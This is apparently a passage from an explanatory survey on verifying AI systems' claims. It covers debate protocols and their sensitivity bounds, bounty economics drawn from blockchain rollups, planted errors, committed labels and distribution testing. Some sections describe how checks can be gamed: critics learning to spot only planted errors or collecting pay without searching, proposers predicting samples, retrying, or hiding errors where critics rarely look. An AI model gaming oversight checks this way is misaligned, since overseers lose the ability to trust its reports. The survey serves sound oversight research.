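*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a corrected version of work from 2025, describes a debate in which Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and at the end human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Alice's reward is larger the further Bob's estimates are from the truth, but only if she was right about whether they were too high or too low.

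Alice gains almost nothing from an error that she can't locate herself. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that each part is 90% likely to be true. The part Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points and she earns little. If she does the same at the next level, his estimate will probably be off by only one point.

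Unfortunately, Bob can use the same numbers against a true claim. Suppose all ten parts are true, but Bob insists that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which. He gives the main claim no chance of being true, which is completely wrong. But he gives each part a 90% chance, which is off by only ten percentage points. After three levels of ten parts each, he is off by only 0.1 points on the case that the judge sees. Alice is right about all 1,000 cases, but she can't show the judge a larger error than that.

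To rule this out, the theory requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong,

$$P(\text{the conclusion is wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

This must hold for every ε, however the errors are related. For "all ten parts are true", ρ is 10, because if exactly one part, chosen at random, is wrong, each part has a 10% chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certainly wrong.

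Stability is necessary for accepting true claims, but not for rejecting false ones. If Alice has no stable argument, she may lose even when she is right. This is a reasonable way for a safety procedure to fail, but it means an honest proposer may be unable to get a true universal claim accepted.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one, and Bob's strategy has to adapt to Alice's. The bound on Bob's work includes the factor $2^{3q}$, where q is the number of parts at each level. For ten parts this is about a billion, so Alice can use only a few parts at a time. Three researchers found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the proof, then joined the paper as authors.

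Results may be worse in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with this procedure on reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They took care to match the rewards to the theory, but still describe the problem they studied as "incentive misalignment".

### Measuring sensitivity

Those three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler debate with a stronger guarantee. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) also proved in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that no other procedure can do much better under the same assumptions. Both results depend on a measure called fractional block sensitivity, which equals the smallest possible ρ in the definition of stability.

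Suppose Alice has split a claim into q parts and said whether each is true. An agreed rule, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true", combines these answers into a conclusion. A set of answers, called a block, is sensitive if changing every answer in it, and no others, reverses the conclusion. Fractional block sensitivity measures how many sensitive blocks fit without overlapping, but also allows fractions of blocks. If it is high, errors that reverse the conclusion could be in many separate places.

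As a linear program, which is a problem of maximising or minimising a sum subject to linear limits, it is

$$\rho = \max \sum_{B} w_B \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{B \ni i} w_B \le 1 \ \text{ for every answer } i, \qquad w_B \ge 0.$$

Here B runs over the sensitive blocks and $w_B$ is the weight of a block. The limit says that the blocks containing any one answer can't have a total weight above 1. A standard theorem says that this maximum equals the minimum of a second linear program, called the dual:

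$$\rho = \min \sum_{i} t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B, \qquad t_i \ge 0.$$

The dual instead gives each answer a weight $t_i$. It minimizes the total weight while requiring the weights in every sensitive block to add up to at least 1. These weights determine how often Bob checks each answer.

If Alice says that all n parts are true, changing any one answer reverses the conclusion, so each answer is a sensitive block by itself. Giving each of these n blocks a weight of 1 stays within the limit, for a total of n. In the dual, every answer needs a weight of at least 1, so the minimum total is also n. Therefore ρ = n.

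Suppose the claim is that most of 600 studies support a drug, and Alice says that 400 do. At least 100 of those 400 answers must be wrong for the claim to be false. The 400 answers can be divided into four blocks of 100, each with a weight of 1, for a total of 4. In the dual, a weight of 1/100 on each of the 400 answers gives every sensitive block a total weight of at least 1, and the weights again add up to 4, so ρ = 4.

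**A bare majority.** Suppose instead that there are 99 studies and Alice says that 50 support the drug. One wrong answer among the 50 would reverse the conclusion. Each of the 50 is a sensitive block on its own, so ρ = 50, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure that Alice is right.

For claims like these, ρ is the number of parts that Alice says are true divided by the number of those parts that must be false to reverse her conclusion.

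| Claim | Parts Alice says are true | Errors needed to reverse it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 1,000 contracts comply | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| At least 950 of 1,000 contracts comply | 1,000 | 51 | 19.6 |
| Most of 600 studies support the drug | 400 | 100 | 4 |
| Most of 99 studies support the drug | 50 | 1 | 50 |

ρ is at most n for any rule that combines n answers, because giving every answer a weight of 1 always satisfies the constraints of the dual. The universal claim reaches this maximum, so no other claim about n parts is more sensitive.

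### How the debate works

Before the debate, the parties agree on a rule for combining answers, a limit on ρ and a number of levels d. Alice first answers the main question. Each level then has four steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into parts and says whether each is true. If the agreed rule doesn't lead from these answers to her answer for the current claim, she loses.
2. Bob works out ρ by solving the dual. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
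3. Otherwise Bob picks one part at random, choosing part i with probability $t_i / \sum_j t_j$.
4. That part becomes the current claim, and Alice has to defend her answer to it.

After d levels, the judge answers the remaining question directly, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

If the main claim is true, an honest Alice always wins, provided she can find a way to split it that stays within the limit and can answer all the parts. If her answer to the main question is wrong, some of her answers about the parts must be wrong too. Correcting all of those would reverse her conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block. The dual gives every such block a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ. The same is true at every level, and therefore

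$$P(\text{Alice loses}) \ge \rho^{-d}.$$

In the drug example, if Alice is wrong, at least 100 of the 400 studies she cites don't support the drug. Bob picks one of the 400 at random and has at least a one-in-four chance of choosing one of these. Picking from all 600 would give him only a one-in-six chance.

Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the answers, and doesn't need to know which ones are wrong. The guarantee also covers every question, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate, which holds only on average. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

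The work required depends heavily on ρ. Suppose every claim splits into 99 parts and there are three levels, giving 99³ = 970,299 possible questions at the bottom.

| Rule at each level | ρ | Smallest chance of catching a false claim | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most parts hold, about two thirds claimed | 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| Most parts hold, 50 claimed | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
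| All parts hold | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

With comfortable majorities, 191 short debates are enough to examine an argument with nearly a million possible questions. If every part of the argument must hold, the debates take about three times as many checks as going through every question once, because Bob's random choices often repeat.

### Why no cleverer debate avoids this

Li and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. They consider a checker that sees Alice's entire argument, can exchange messages with her without limit, and can request human judgement on any m questions. This gives it every advantage of an honest Bob and a judge working together. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then another possible set of human judgements reverses the correct answer to the main question but changes the checker's probability of accepting the claim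 by at most $m\rho^{-d}$.

Suppose a universal claim covers 970,299 cases, all of them good, and the checker looks at m of them. However it chooses them, there is at least one case that it looks at with probability at most m/970,299. If that case were bad, the claim would be false, but the checker would usually behave exactly as before.

It follows that a checker with an error rate of at most ε, for both true and false claims, needs

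$$m \ge (1 - 2\varepsilon)\rho^d$$

questions. For ε = 5%, this is 58 questions when ρ = 4, but about 873,000 when ρ = 99.

The bound counts every question that reaches a human and every question whose answer Bob looks up or works out by predicting the judge. It is therefore consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge checks one step but Bob may have to check every step.

A universal claim about many unrelated cases is therefore the hardest kind of claim for debate. If the debaters learn about the cases only by asking for judgements, no debate procedure can reliably do much better than checking nearly every case. To do better, they need either a weaker claim or some structure that connects the cases.

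A similar limit applies when there is no second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes procedures in which a single AI system proves its answer to a much weaker checker. The paper cites an earlier proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that this can't work for all computations that rely on outside judgements. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the checker has to verify every one. Chen, Kalai and Xi's procedures work when the conclusion survives errors in a small fraction of the judgements, or when the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern.

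### Weakening the claim

Allowing a few exceptions makes a claim much easier to check. Changing "all 1,000 contracts comply" to "at least 950 comply" reduces ρ from 1,000 to 19.6, but anyone relying on the weaker claim has to accept that up to 50 contracts may not comply.

Li and colleagues consider a limit on sensitivity natural, because people should distrust an argument that depends on many uncertain judgements all being right. This makes sense for scientific evidence, where a conclusion that rests on 50 of 99 studies is weak, but it is less convincing when the user has a good reason to care about every case. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* itself mentions misplaced commas in laws and contracts that cost companies and governments millions. A claim that no contract contains such an error is very sensitive because a single error is expensive, and a proposer can't make the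 claim less sensitive by arguing better.

Chen and colleagues suggest making conclusions more robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps against individual mistakes in judgment, but it doesn't help anyone find a single bad contract among a thousand, because someone still has to pick that contract before the group can judge it.

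### Using structure and knowledge

The lower bound also assumes that all the questions at the bottom of the argument are different. Li and colleagues point out that if they are all the same question, one answer settles everything. Similarly, if 1,000 contracts come from three templates and the disputed clause is identical within each template, the judge has to read only three clauses. A person or program must first confirm that the clauses are identical.

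The other main assumption is that human judgement is a "black box", so the debaters can learn about it only by asking questions. Li and colleagues leave open two ways around the bound. One is to use the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits on what she can compute. The other is to relax the black-box assumption. For ordinary computer programs, access to the code makes much stronger checks possible, as a later section explains, but Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can "read the code" of human judgement.

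Critics that search for bugs have more than black-box access to the cases, because they can read the program. This lets them break well over half of the faulty programs in some tests while trying only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. An AI critic may similarly have learned that errors in contracts tend to occur in late amendments or clauses copied from older documents, and look there first. Such shortcuts are consistent with the lower bound, but they can't work for every arrangement of errors. A critic that relies on them will miss errors in unusual places, including places that a dishonest proposer chose because the critic rarely looks there.

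Many arguments combine both kinds of claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most important problems can be split into parts that depend on every detail, such as mathematical proofs, and parts that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts and use debate for the rest.

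## Paying for the search when false claims are few

Even a critic that knows where errors tend to be has to spend something on every claim it checks. If nearly all the claims are true, nearly all of that spending finds nothing. Let q be the share of claims that are false, d the critic's detection rate, R the reward for a valid counterexample and C the cost of searching one claim. Searching then pays only if

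$$q\,d\,R > C.$$

Suppose a search costs \$10, the detection rate is 50% and one claim in 1,000 is false. The reward must then exceed 10 / (0.001 × 0.5) = \$20,000 for the critic to profit on average. The critic wins it about once in 2,000 searches, so a critic who spends \$20,000 on 2,000 searches has a 37% chance of winning nothing.

Finding one real error also costs \$20,000, however the user arranges the payment, because it takes 2,000 searches at \$10 each. If a false claim would do less than \$20,000 of damage, accepting the occasional error is cheaper.

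Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, use nearly the same condition in a proposal for AI agents that stake money on their work. They expect the condition to become easier to meet as models improve, because searches will get cheaper and detect more. But better models also make fewer false claims. If the cost of a search falls tenfold while false claims become a hundred times rarer, the required reward rises tenfold.

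### The verifier's dilemma

As q approaches zero, the required reward C/(qd) grows without limit, so no bounded reward is enough. In 2015, Loi Luu and colleagues named this problem the verifier's dilemma in their work on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain together. If checking deters all cheating, checkers find nothing and have no reason to continue, and once they stop, cheating becomes profitable again.

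Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, state the dilemma as a theorem with three assumptions:

1. The checker can report only "success" or "fail".
2. An honest proof always passes an honest check.
3. Checking costs something.

Under these assumptions, no system of payments has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in which the proposer and the checker are both honest. (In such an equilibrium, each side always does the same thing, and neither could gain by changing alone.) If the proposer is always honest, a diligent checker always reports "success". A checker who sends the same report without looking receives the same payment and saves the cost of checking.

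Miners can gain noticeably by skipping verification. Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, modelled the blockchain Ethereum when miners produced its blocks and earned nothing for verifying each other's. In one example, each of ten equal miners would normally earn 10% of the rewards, but one who skips verification earns 12.2%. The example assumes blocks that take over three seconds to verify, and the effect on Ethereum at the time was small.

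The theorem still allows equilibria in which both sides randomize. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) derives one for a proposer who cheats on purpose. Checking costs C. The checker wins the proposer's deposit R by catching a false claim and loses L by missing one, while the proposer gains U by cheating undetected. In equilibrium, the proposer cheats with probability C/(R + L), and the checker checks with probability U/(R + U).

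With C = \$1, R = \$1 million, L = \$100,000 and U = \$1 billion, the checker checks 99.9% of the time, and about one claim in a billion is false and goes unnoticed. Raising the prize to \$100 million lowers the checking rate to 90.9%, but the chance of an unnoticed false claim stays the same because the proposer cheats less often. Adding checkers doesn't help either. With twelve, each checks only 44% of the time, and the chance that at least one of them checks is still 99.9%.

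These results depend on the proposer adjusting to the size of the bounty. An AI proposer's honest mistakes don't become rarer just because the bounty rises, so in that case a larger bounty should lead to more searching.

### Optimistic rollups

An optimistic rollup processes transactions outside Ethereum to save money. It posts a claim about the result on Ethereum, backed by a deposit, and Ethereum accepts the claim unless someone proves it wrong within a challenge window, usually a week. The three leading rollups secured over \$30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025).

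*How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena and colleagues, 2016) described an early version of this challenge game. Both sides pay a deposit, which they lose if they submit a false solution or challenge a correct one. In the basic version, the outcome is reliable only if at least one participant can and will check the whole solution and report any error. Even that may not be enough, because attackers can try to outspend the defenders (Donno, 2024, *Fraud proofs war*).

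On Arbitrum One, one of the largest rollups, someone posts a claim about once an hour, with a bond of 3,600 ETH (Ethereum's currency). A challenger posts a rival claim. The two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, which Ethereum checks itself, and put up further bonds of 555 and 79 ETH along the way. According to Arbitrum, dishonest parties lose all their bonds, while honest ones get theirs back and defenders share 1% of the forfeited money.

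Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* explains that the bounty is small because an attacker can sometimes profit by also posting the bonds on the honest side. If the winner received the loser's whole bond, an attacker could challenge itself under another name and get its money back after delaying everyone's withdrawals. Users who offer bounties for errors in AI claims face the same risk if one company controls both the proposer and the critic.

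Competition between critics also raises the necessary prize. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) shows that if N challengers all search and one is picked at random to win, the prize must cover the cost of all N searches. In the \$10 example, ten critics that find the same errors would need a prize of \$200,000 instead of \$20,000.

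In *One Node, Two Roles*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the Arbitrum bond at about \$9.8 million and the cost of running a checking computer at \$1 an hour. A bounty of one per cent of the bond would be \$98,000. A checker that never misses a false claim and keeps the whole bounty would break even if one hourly claim in 98,000 were false, or about one every 11 years. If the bond makes false claims rarer than that, the bounty doesn't cover the cost of checking.

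Public counts of real challenges are scarce, and a low count could mean either that there was little fraud or that nobody was looking. On Arbitrum, only approved parties could post or challenge claims until February 2025, when the process was opened to everyone (The Block, *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'*, 2025).

Arbitrum's rules still provide no pay just for checking. The system relies partly on users who want to protect their own money, and partly on fixed funding. In a proposal reproduced in Event Horizon's *Funds to bootstrap the first BoLD validator*, the Arbitrum Foundation asked for 4,234 ETH to cover one full set of bonds for a first honest validator. It asked for another 500 ETH, which it expected to last three years, to pay others who post claims.

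### Planting errors

A designer can make sure there is always something to find by planting false claims and paying the same reward for finding them as for finding real errors. In the \$10 example, replacing 2% of the claims with false ones raises the false share to about 2.1%, so the reward has to exceed only 10 / (0.021 × 0.5), or about \$950.

| Real claims that are false | Reward needed without planting | Reward needed with 2% planted |
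|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | \$2,000 | \$671 |
| 1 in 1,000 | \$20,000 | \$953 |
| 1 in 10,000 | \$200,000 | \$995 |
| None | No reward is enough | \$1,000 |

A reward slightly above \$1,000 is therefore enough, however rare real errors become. The critic also gets paid about once in 95 searches instead of once in 2,000. The expected payment per claim still equals the cost of the search, about \$10, both with planted claims (0.021 × 0.5 × \$950) and without them (0.001 × 0.5 × \$20,000). The designer also has to produce the planted claims, be sure that they are false, and withdraw them before anyone relies on them.

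Planting fails if critics can tell which errors are planted. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, warns that if only certain participants make deliberate mistakes, checkers may look only at those participants' claims. An AI critic might learn to recognise the style of the model that writes the planted errors. If it could spot them all without a search, it would earn about 48 cents for each \$10 search of the remaining claims.

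Planting errors can also fail if they are easier to find than real ones. Suppose a \$2 search finds 90% of planted errors but only 10% of real ones, while a \$10 search finds 95% of planted errors and 50% of real ones. With a reward of \$950, a critic earns a profit of about \$15 per claim from the cheap search and about \$8.50 from the thorough one. A critic that maximises its profit will therefore choose the cheap search and miss 90% of the real errors.

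A third problem arises when one report contains both a planted error and a real one. If the designer pays once per report, the critic has no reason to keep searching after finding the planted error. The designer knows which error was planted, so it can send the critic back to search for others and pay for each separately.

### Testing whether the checker did the work

Blockchain researchers have also proposed "attention challenges", which require checkers to show that they are doing their job. *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) describes a version in which the rollup occasionally picks a checker at random after someone posts a claim. The checker must quickly supply two values that anyone who had redone the computation would know. The system uses a fixed formula to combine them and compares the result with the posted claim. A checker that doesn't answer in time pays a penalty.

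In Lee's model, penalties under \$1,000 and tests in under 1% of rounds are enough to keep all the checkers attentive. The model assumes rational players, so results on a live rollup might differ.

One operator can also pass such tests under several names after doing the work once. Anchuri and colleagues estimate that under the default settings of one such test, an extra name costs an existing operator \$0.91 an hour, while a newcomer, who also has to pay for a computer, spends \$1.91. If the total reward doesn't fall as more names register, the scheme can support at most two independent operators with one name each. Someone who pays for ten AI critics may likewise get one model's answer ten times.

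Attention tests suit rollups because redoing a computation produces values that the system can check. A search for counterexamples may not produce any such values. A user could ask a critic for the date of a randomly chosen contract, but a correct answer would show only that the critic had opened the contract, not that it had looked carefully for errors.

Landis suggests hiding rewards, or "Easter eggs", that a checker can find only by searching properly. This doesn't require anyone to post a false claim, but a checker could learn to look for the eggs instead of errors.

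### Critics that pay no bill

The inequality applies directly to a company that pays to run an AI critic and keeps the bounties. The model doesn't pay for the search, and if it simply follows instructions, it may search until its budget runs out, even when it is unlikely to find anything.

Having few false claims also makes training harder, because a critic like *RLAC*'s learns only when it can compare a successful attempt with a failed one. Suppose it makes four independent attempts on each claim, and each has a 50% chance of finding a counterexample if there is one. The attempts on a false claim then include both a success and a failure 87.5% of the time, while attempts on a true claim all fail. If one claim in 1,000 is false, the critic gets less than one useful comparison on average. Planting errors in 2% of the claims raises this to about 18.

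If the designer penalizes failed objections, the critic learns from the true claims not to object, because never objecting is right for about 99.9% of these claims. If the designer also penalizes computing time, the original inequality applies again, with reward points instead of dollars.

This argument about training is an inference from how the method works. The blockchain results are theorems and models about players who weigh costs against payments, so they don't show how rare errors must be before a trained critic stops improving. Experiments would have to measure that and test whether skill at finding planted errors carries over to real ones. Planting too many errors is also risky. When Zouak and colleagues trained a model only to imitate counterexamples to false claims, it stopped recognising true theorems.

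### Choosing how to pay

Random audits are aimed at the proposer instead of the critic. Suppose someone thoroughly checks a randomly chosen share p of the claims. A cheat gains z if nobody checks its claim and loses s if somebody does. Landis shows that cheating doesn't pay if

$$p > \frac{z}{z+s}.$$

If the gain from cheating is 24 times the penalty, audits must cover more than 96% of claims to deter it, which saves almost nothing compared with checking every claim. If the penalty is 24 times the gain, just over 4% is enough. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, criticise schemes with rare audits because they require large deposits and detect few cheats. Rare audits also miss most honest mistakes, since a 4% audit examines only 4% of them.

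| Method | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | The user runs the critic or can inspect its search | A hidden critic can take the money without searching |
| Bounty | Errors are fairly common and easy to confirm | The necessary prize grows as errors become rarer |
| Planted errors | Real errors are rare but the designer can imitate them | The critic may learn to find only the planted ones |
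| Random audits | The proposer may cheat on purpose and has much to lose | They miss most honest mistakes |

Someone who runs their own AI critic should usually give it a fixed budget and inspect the search logs. A bounty adds little in that case, unless it is part of the critic's training.

When the user can't see an outside critic's work, the critic needs a reward that depends on what it finds. Adding a flat fee doesn't reduce the necessary bounty, because a lazy critic collects it too. A bounty alone is simplest if errors are common. If they are rare, the user should add planted errors, make them as hard to find as real ones, and vary who or what writes them. Audits are worth adding when the proposer has put up a deposit larger than anything it could gain by cheating.

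## Checking claims about rates, majorities and distributions

A bounty for each counterexample makes sense when one counterexample refutes the claim. Suppose a company claims that its support chatbot answered at least 90% of 10,000 customer questions correctly. The claim allows 1,000 wrong answers, so a critic could collect 1,000 bounties without refuting it. To check the claim, someone has to look at answers that neither the company nor the critic chose.

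### Why chosen exceptions prove so little

Suppose the claim is that at least 90% of 10,000 answers are correct. A critic could show the judge 50 terrible answers whether exactly 9,000 are correct, which makes the claim true, or only 8,500 are, which makes it false. The 50 answers are therefore no evidence about the rate. The critic could refute the claim by presenting enough exceptions, as with a claim about a majority, but that would take 1,001 exceptions, and the judge would have to confirm each one.

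The strength of the evidence depends on how the critic found the exceptions. If the critic picks 100 answers at random and 25 are wrong, that is strong evidence against the claim, because a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would do this badly in fewer than one in 70,000 such samples. But the same 25 wrong answers are almost no evidence against it if the critic searched all 10,000 answers to find them.

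Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, draw a similar distinction between failure cases, which are single examples, and failure modes, which are patterns. They express a failure mode as a claim about a rate, for example that a model's summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words more than 20% of the time. When they had AI systems search other models for such patterns using existing methods, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false on average, depending on the method.

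### Committing before the sample

The repair is for the proposer to commit to a label for every item before anyone knows which items the judge will check. For the chatbot, it could work like this:

1. The proposer labels each of the 10,000 answers "correct" or "wrong" and hands over the list. At one bit per label, it takes up only 1,250 bytes.
2. The judge confirms that at least 9,300 labels say "correct".
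3. The judge draws 500 of the answers labelled "correct" at random.
4. The critic disputes any of those 500 labels that it considers mistaken, and the judge or a validator rules on each dispute.
5. The judge accepts the claim if at most nine of the 500 labels are mistaken.

The second step requires 9,300 "correct" labels to leave a margin. With that many, the claim is false only if at least 301 of them are mistaken, which a modest sample will usually reveal. With only 9,000, a single mistake could make the claim false, and the sample would probably miss it. Nobody needs to check the answers labelled "wrong", because labelling a correct answer "wrong" only hurts the proposer.

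The table shows how the test treats three proposers who each label 9,300 answers "correct".

| Answers that are really correct | Mistaken "correct" labels | Expected mistakes among 500 | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,207 | 93 | 5 | 97% |
| 8,999 | 301 | 16 | 3% |
| 8,500 | 800 | 43 | under one in a million |

The judge could also ignore the labels and count correct answers in a random sample. To distinguish 9,207 from 8,999 as reliably, the judge would have to assess about 2,000 answers. With the labels, the judge only has to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 3% one. If the critic disputes only mistaken labels, the judge rules on about five of the careful proposer's answers instead of 500.

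This saving depends on how many mistaken labels the critic catches. If it catches only 60% of them, a chatbot with 8,999 correct answers passes about half the time instead of 3% of the time. The judge should therefore also check some of the labels that nobody disputed.

The judge's errors matter less here than they do for a universal claim. If the judge would wrongly overturn 0.1% of good labels, a critic that can identify all of them will find about one in every two samples, and that one error usually won't push the count past the limit of nine.

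### How late labels and chosen samples break the test

Suppose only 8,500 answers are correct, but the judge draws 500 of the 10,000 before the proposer has labelled anything. About 75 of the 500 are wrong. The proposer labels those 500 honestly and calls all the other 9,500 answers correct. The list now has about 9,925 "correct" labels. About 1,425 of them are mistaken, but none of those are in the sample, so the false claim passes every time. The same trick works if the proposer commits to the labels before the draw but can predict it, for example if the judge always uses the same random seed.

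Letting the proposer choose the sample is just as bad, since it can pick 500 of the 8,500 correct answers. If the critic chooses, the honest proposer with 93 mistaken labels loses, because the critic can include ten of them, which is enough to exceed the limit.

The judge also has to limit retries. A proposer with 8,999 correct answers passes about 3% of the time, but if it can ask for a new sample after each failure, it has a better than even chance of passing within 25 attempts.

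### Claims about a whole distribution

A company that sells data might claim that its records follow a certain distribution. A buyer can test the claim by drawing random records, and the seller can help because it knows the whole distribution, though it may lie. Chiesa and Gur (2018), in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, began the study of how much such an untrusted helper can reduce the number of samples the buyer needs.

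Sometimes the helper greatly reduces the number of samples needed. Suppose the claim is that the records use at most half of n possible values. Without help, the buyer needs on the order of n / log n samples. With help, the seller lists the values in use, and the buyer then draws random records and rejects the claim if any of them has a value not on the list. If every list of the allowed length would miss at least 10% of the records, 29 random records are enough to refute the claim with 95% probability, however large n is. As with the chatbot, the seller must hand over the list before the buyer draws the records.

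A helper is no use for confirming that data are uniform, with all k values equally likely. For example, with a million possible values, the buyer can distinguish uniform data from data that use only half of the values, equally often, mainly by counting repeats. In 100 samples, there will almost certainly be no repeats in either case, so the buyer can't tell them apart. In 5,000 samples, the buyer can expect about 12.5 matching pairs from the uniform data and 25 from the other. In general, the buyer needs on the order of √k samples, which is about 1,000 for a million values.

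Chiesa and Gur give a short argument for why a helper can't reduce the number of samples the buyer needs. There is only one uniform distribution over k given values, so the buyer could write an honest helper's proof without the helper. If that proof made fewer samples enough, the buyer wouldn't need the helper to use fewer, but statisticians have proved that a buyer without help can't use fewer.

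### A guessing game that shows data are not uniform

Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, reverse the task. They argue that buyers rarely want uniform data anyway, since anyone can generate it, and are more likely to pay for data that differ from it. In their protocol, a seller can show this with a number of samples that doesn't grow with k:

1. The buyer secretly flips a coin.
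2. On heads, the buyer picks one of the k values at random. On tails, the buyer takes the value of a random record from the data.
3. The buyer sends this value to the helper, who guesses whether it came from the data.
4. The buyer accepts if the guess is right.

Let S be the set of values for which the helper guesses "data". If p(S) is the share of records with values in S and u(S) is the share of the k values that are in S, then

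$$P(\text{right}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1-u(S)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + p(S) - u(S)\bigr).$$

The total variation distance between the data and the uniform distribution is the largest value of p(S) − u(S) over all sets S. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and at most 1. The best possible helper is therefore right with probability (1 + distance)/2.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible values and the data use only 200 of them, equally often. The distance from uniform is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. An honest helper guesses "data" for those 200 values and "uniform" for the rest. It is right about all values from the data and 80% of uniform values, or 90% overall. If the data use 900 values instead, the distance is 0.1, and the same strategy is right about all values from the data but only 10% of uniform values, or 55% overall. No helper can do better, even a dishonest one.

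One guess doesn't reliably distinguish a 90% chance of guessing right from a 55% chance, but the buyer can repeat the game with new samples. If the buyer plays 20 rounds and requires at least 16 right guesses, the helper succeeds about 96% of the time at distance 0.8 and at most 2% of the time at distance 0.1. With a billion possible values, this still takes at most 20 records, while confirming that the data are uniform would take on the order of 32,000.

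The asymmetry resembles the one for universal claims. A critic who knows how the data depart from uniformity can easily prove it, but a proposer who knows that the data are uniform can add nothing useful to the samples. A critic's bad guess is also weak evidence of uniformity, because the critic may not know where the departure is. This asymmetry hardly affects the chatbot claim, because each answer is either correct or wrong, and with only two values √k is about 1.4.

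The coin has to stay secret, because a helper who saw it could always answer correctly. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping the coins secret provably matters when checking distributions but makes no difference when checking properties of functions. Secret coins also help with some harder confirmations. A buyer alone needs almost N samples to estimate how many of N values are in use, or how far the data are from uniform. With a helper and secret coins, the buyer can check the answer using about √N samples, ignoring slower-growing factors.

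Canonne and colleagues adapt the guessing game to a claim that two variables, such as age and income, are related. The buyer takes two random records and sends the helper either the age and income from the first, or the age from the first and the income from the second. If the variables are unrelated, the helper can't tell which kind of pair it received.

### Choosing between two models with one check

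A buyer may also want to know which of two AI models makes fewer errors. Comparing them is hard if both are good, because a random sample contains few cases on which they differ. It is also expensive if finding the right answer requires an experiment. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, give the example of models that predict how proteins interact, where checking a prediction may involve making the proteins and imaging them.

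Their buyer, called the learner, talks to two competing helpers and assumes that one of them is honest, without knowing which. The learner needs to find out the truth for only one input. Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question about each of about a million inputs and disagree on 1,000 of them. Model A is right on 700 of those and model B on 300. Where the models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements matter. The method has three parts:

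1. The helpers count the disagreements. One states the total and the other challenges it by repeated halving, as in the debate about counting primes, until a false total comes down to one input that the learner can check.
2. The learner picks random numbers from 1 to 1,000 and asks for the disagreements at those positions in the list. The helpers use the same counting method to prove that they have supplied the right ones, so neither can choose the sample.
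3. Both helpers report the right answer for each sampled disagreement. If their reports differ, the learner runs one experiment on one disputed input, then uses all the answers from the helper who was right about it.

In a random sample of 50 inputs on which the models disagree, model A has a 99.8% chance of coming out ahead. A random sample of 1,000 of the million inputs would contain only about one disagreement.

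In general, except with a small probability, the learner chooses a model that makes at most 1 + ε times as many errors as the better model. The communication grows in proportion to (1 + 1/ε²) times a fixed power of d, the number of binary digits in an input. With only one helper, the learner would have to find out the truth for almost every input.

The heavy computation falls to the helpers, who may have to run both models on all $2^d$ inputs unless they already know where the models disagree. That is about a million inputs for d = 20 but about $10^{30}$ for d = 100. Canetti and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no general method can avoid this exponential computation, even if the helpers can read the models' code. The helpers can do much less work if each model depends on only a few known digits of the input, or if the learner tolerates a small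 fixed error rate on top of the factor 1 + ε.

The guarantee also fails if both helpers are wrong about the same input, because they then have no dispute for the learner to settle and the wrong answer counts. This is a serious concern if the two helpers are copies of one AI model.

### Testing a hypothesis through its implications

Many scientific claims don't come with a list of items to sample. One example is the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system for testing such claims. One AI agent proposes a measurable implication of the claim, and another writes and runs an analysis to test it.

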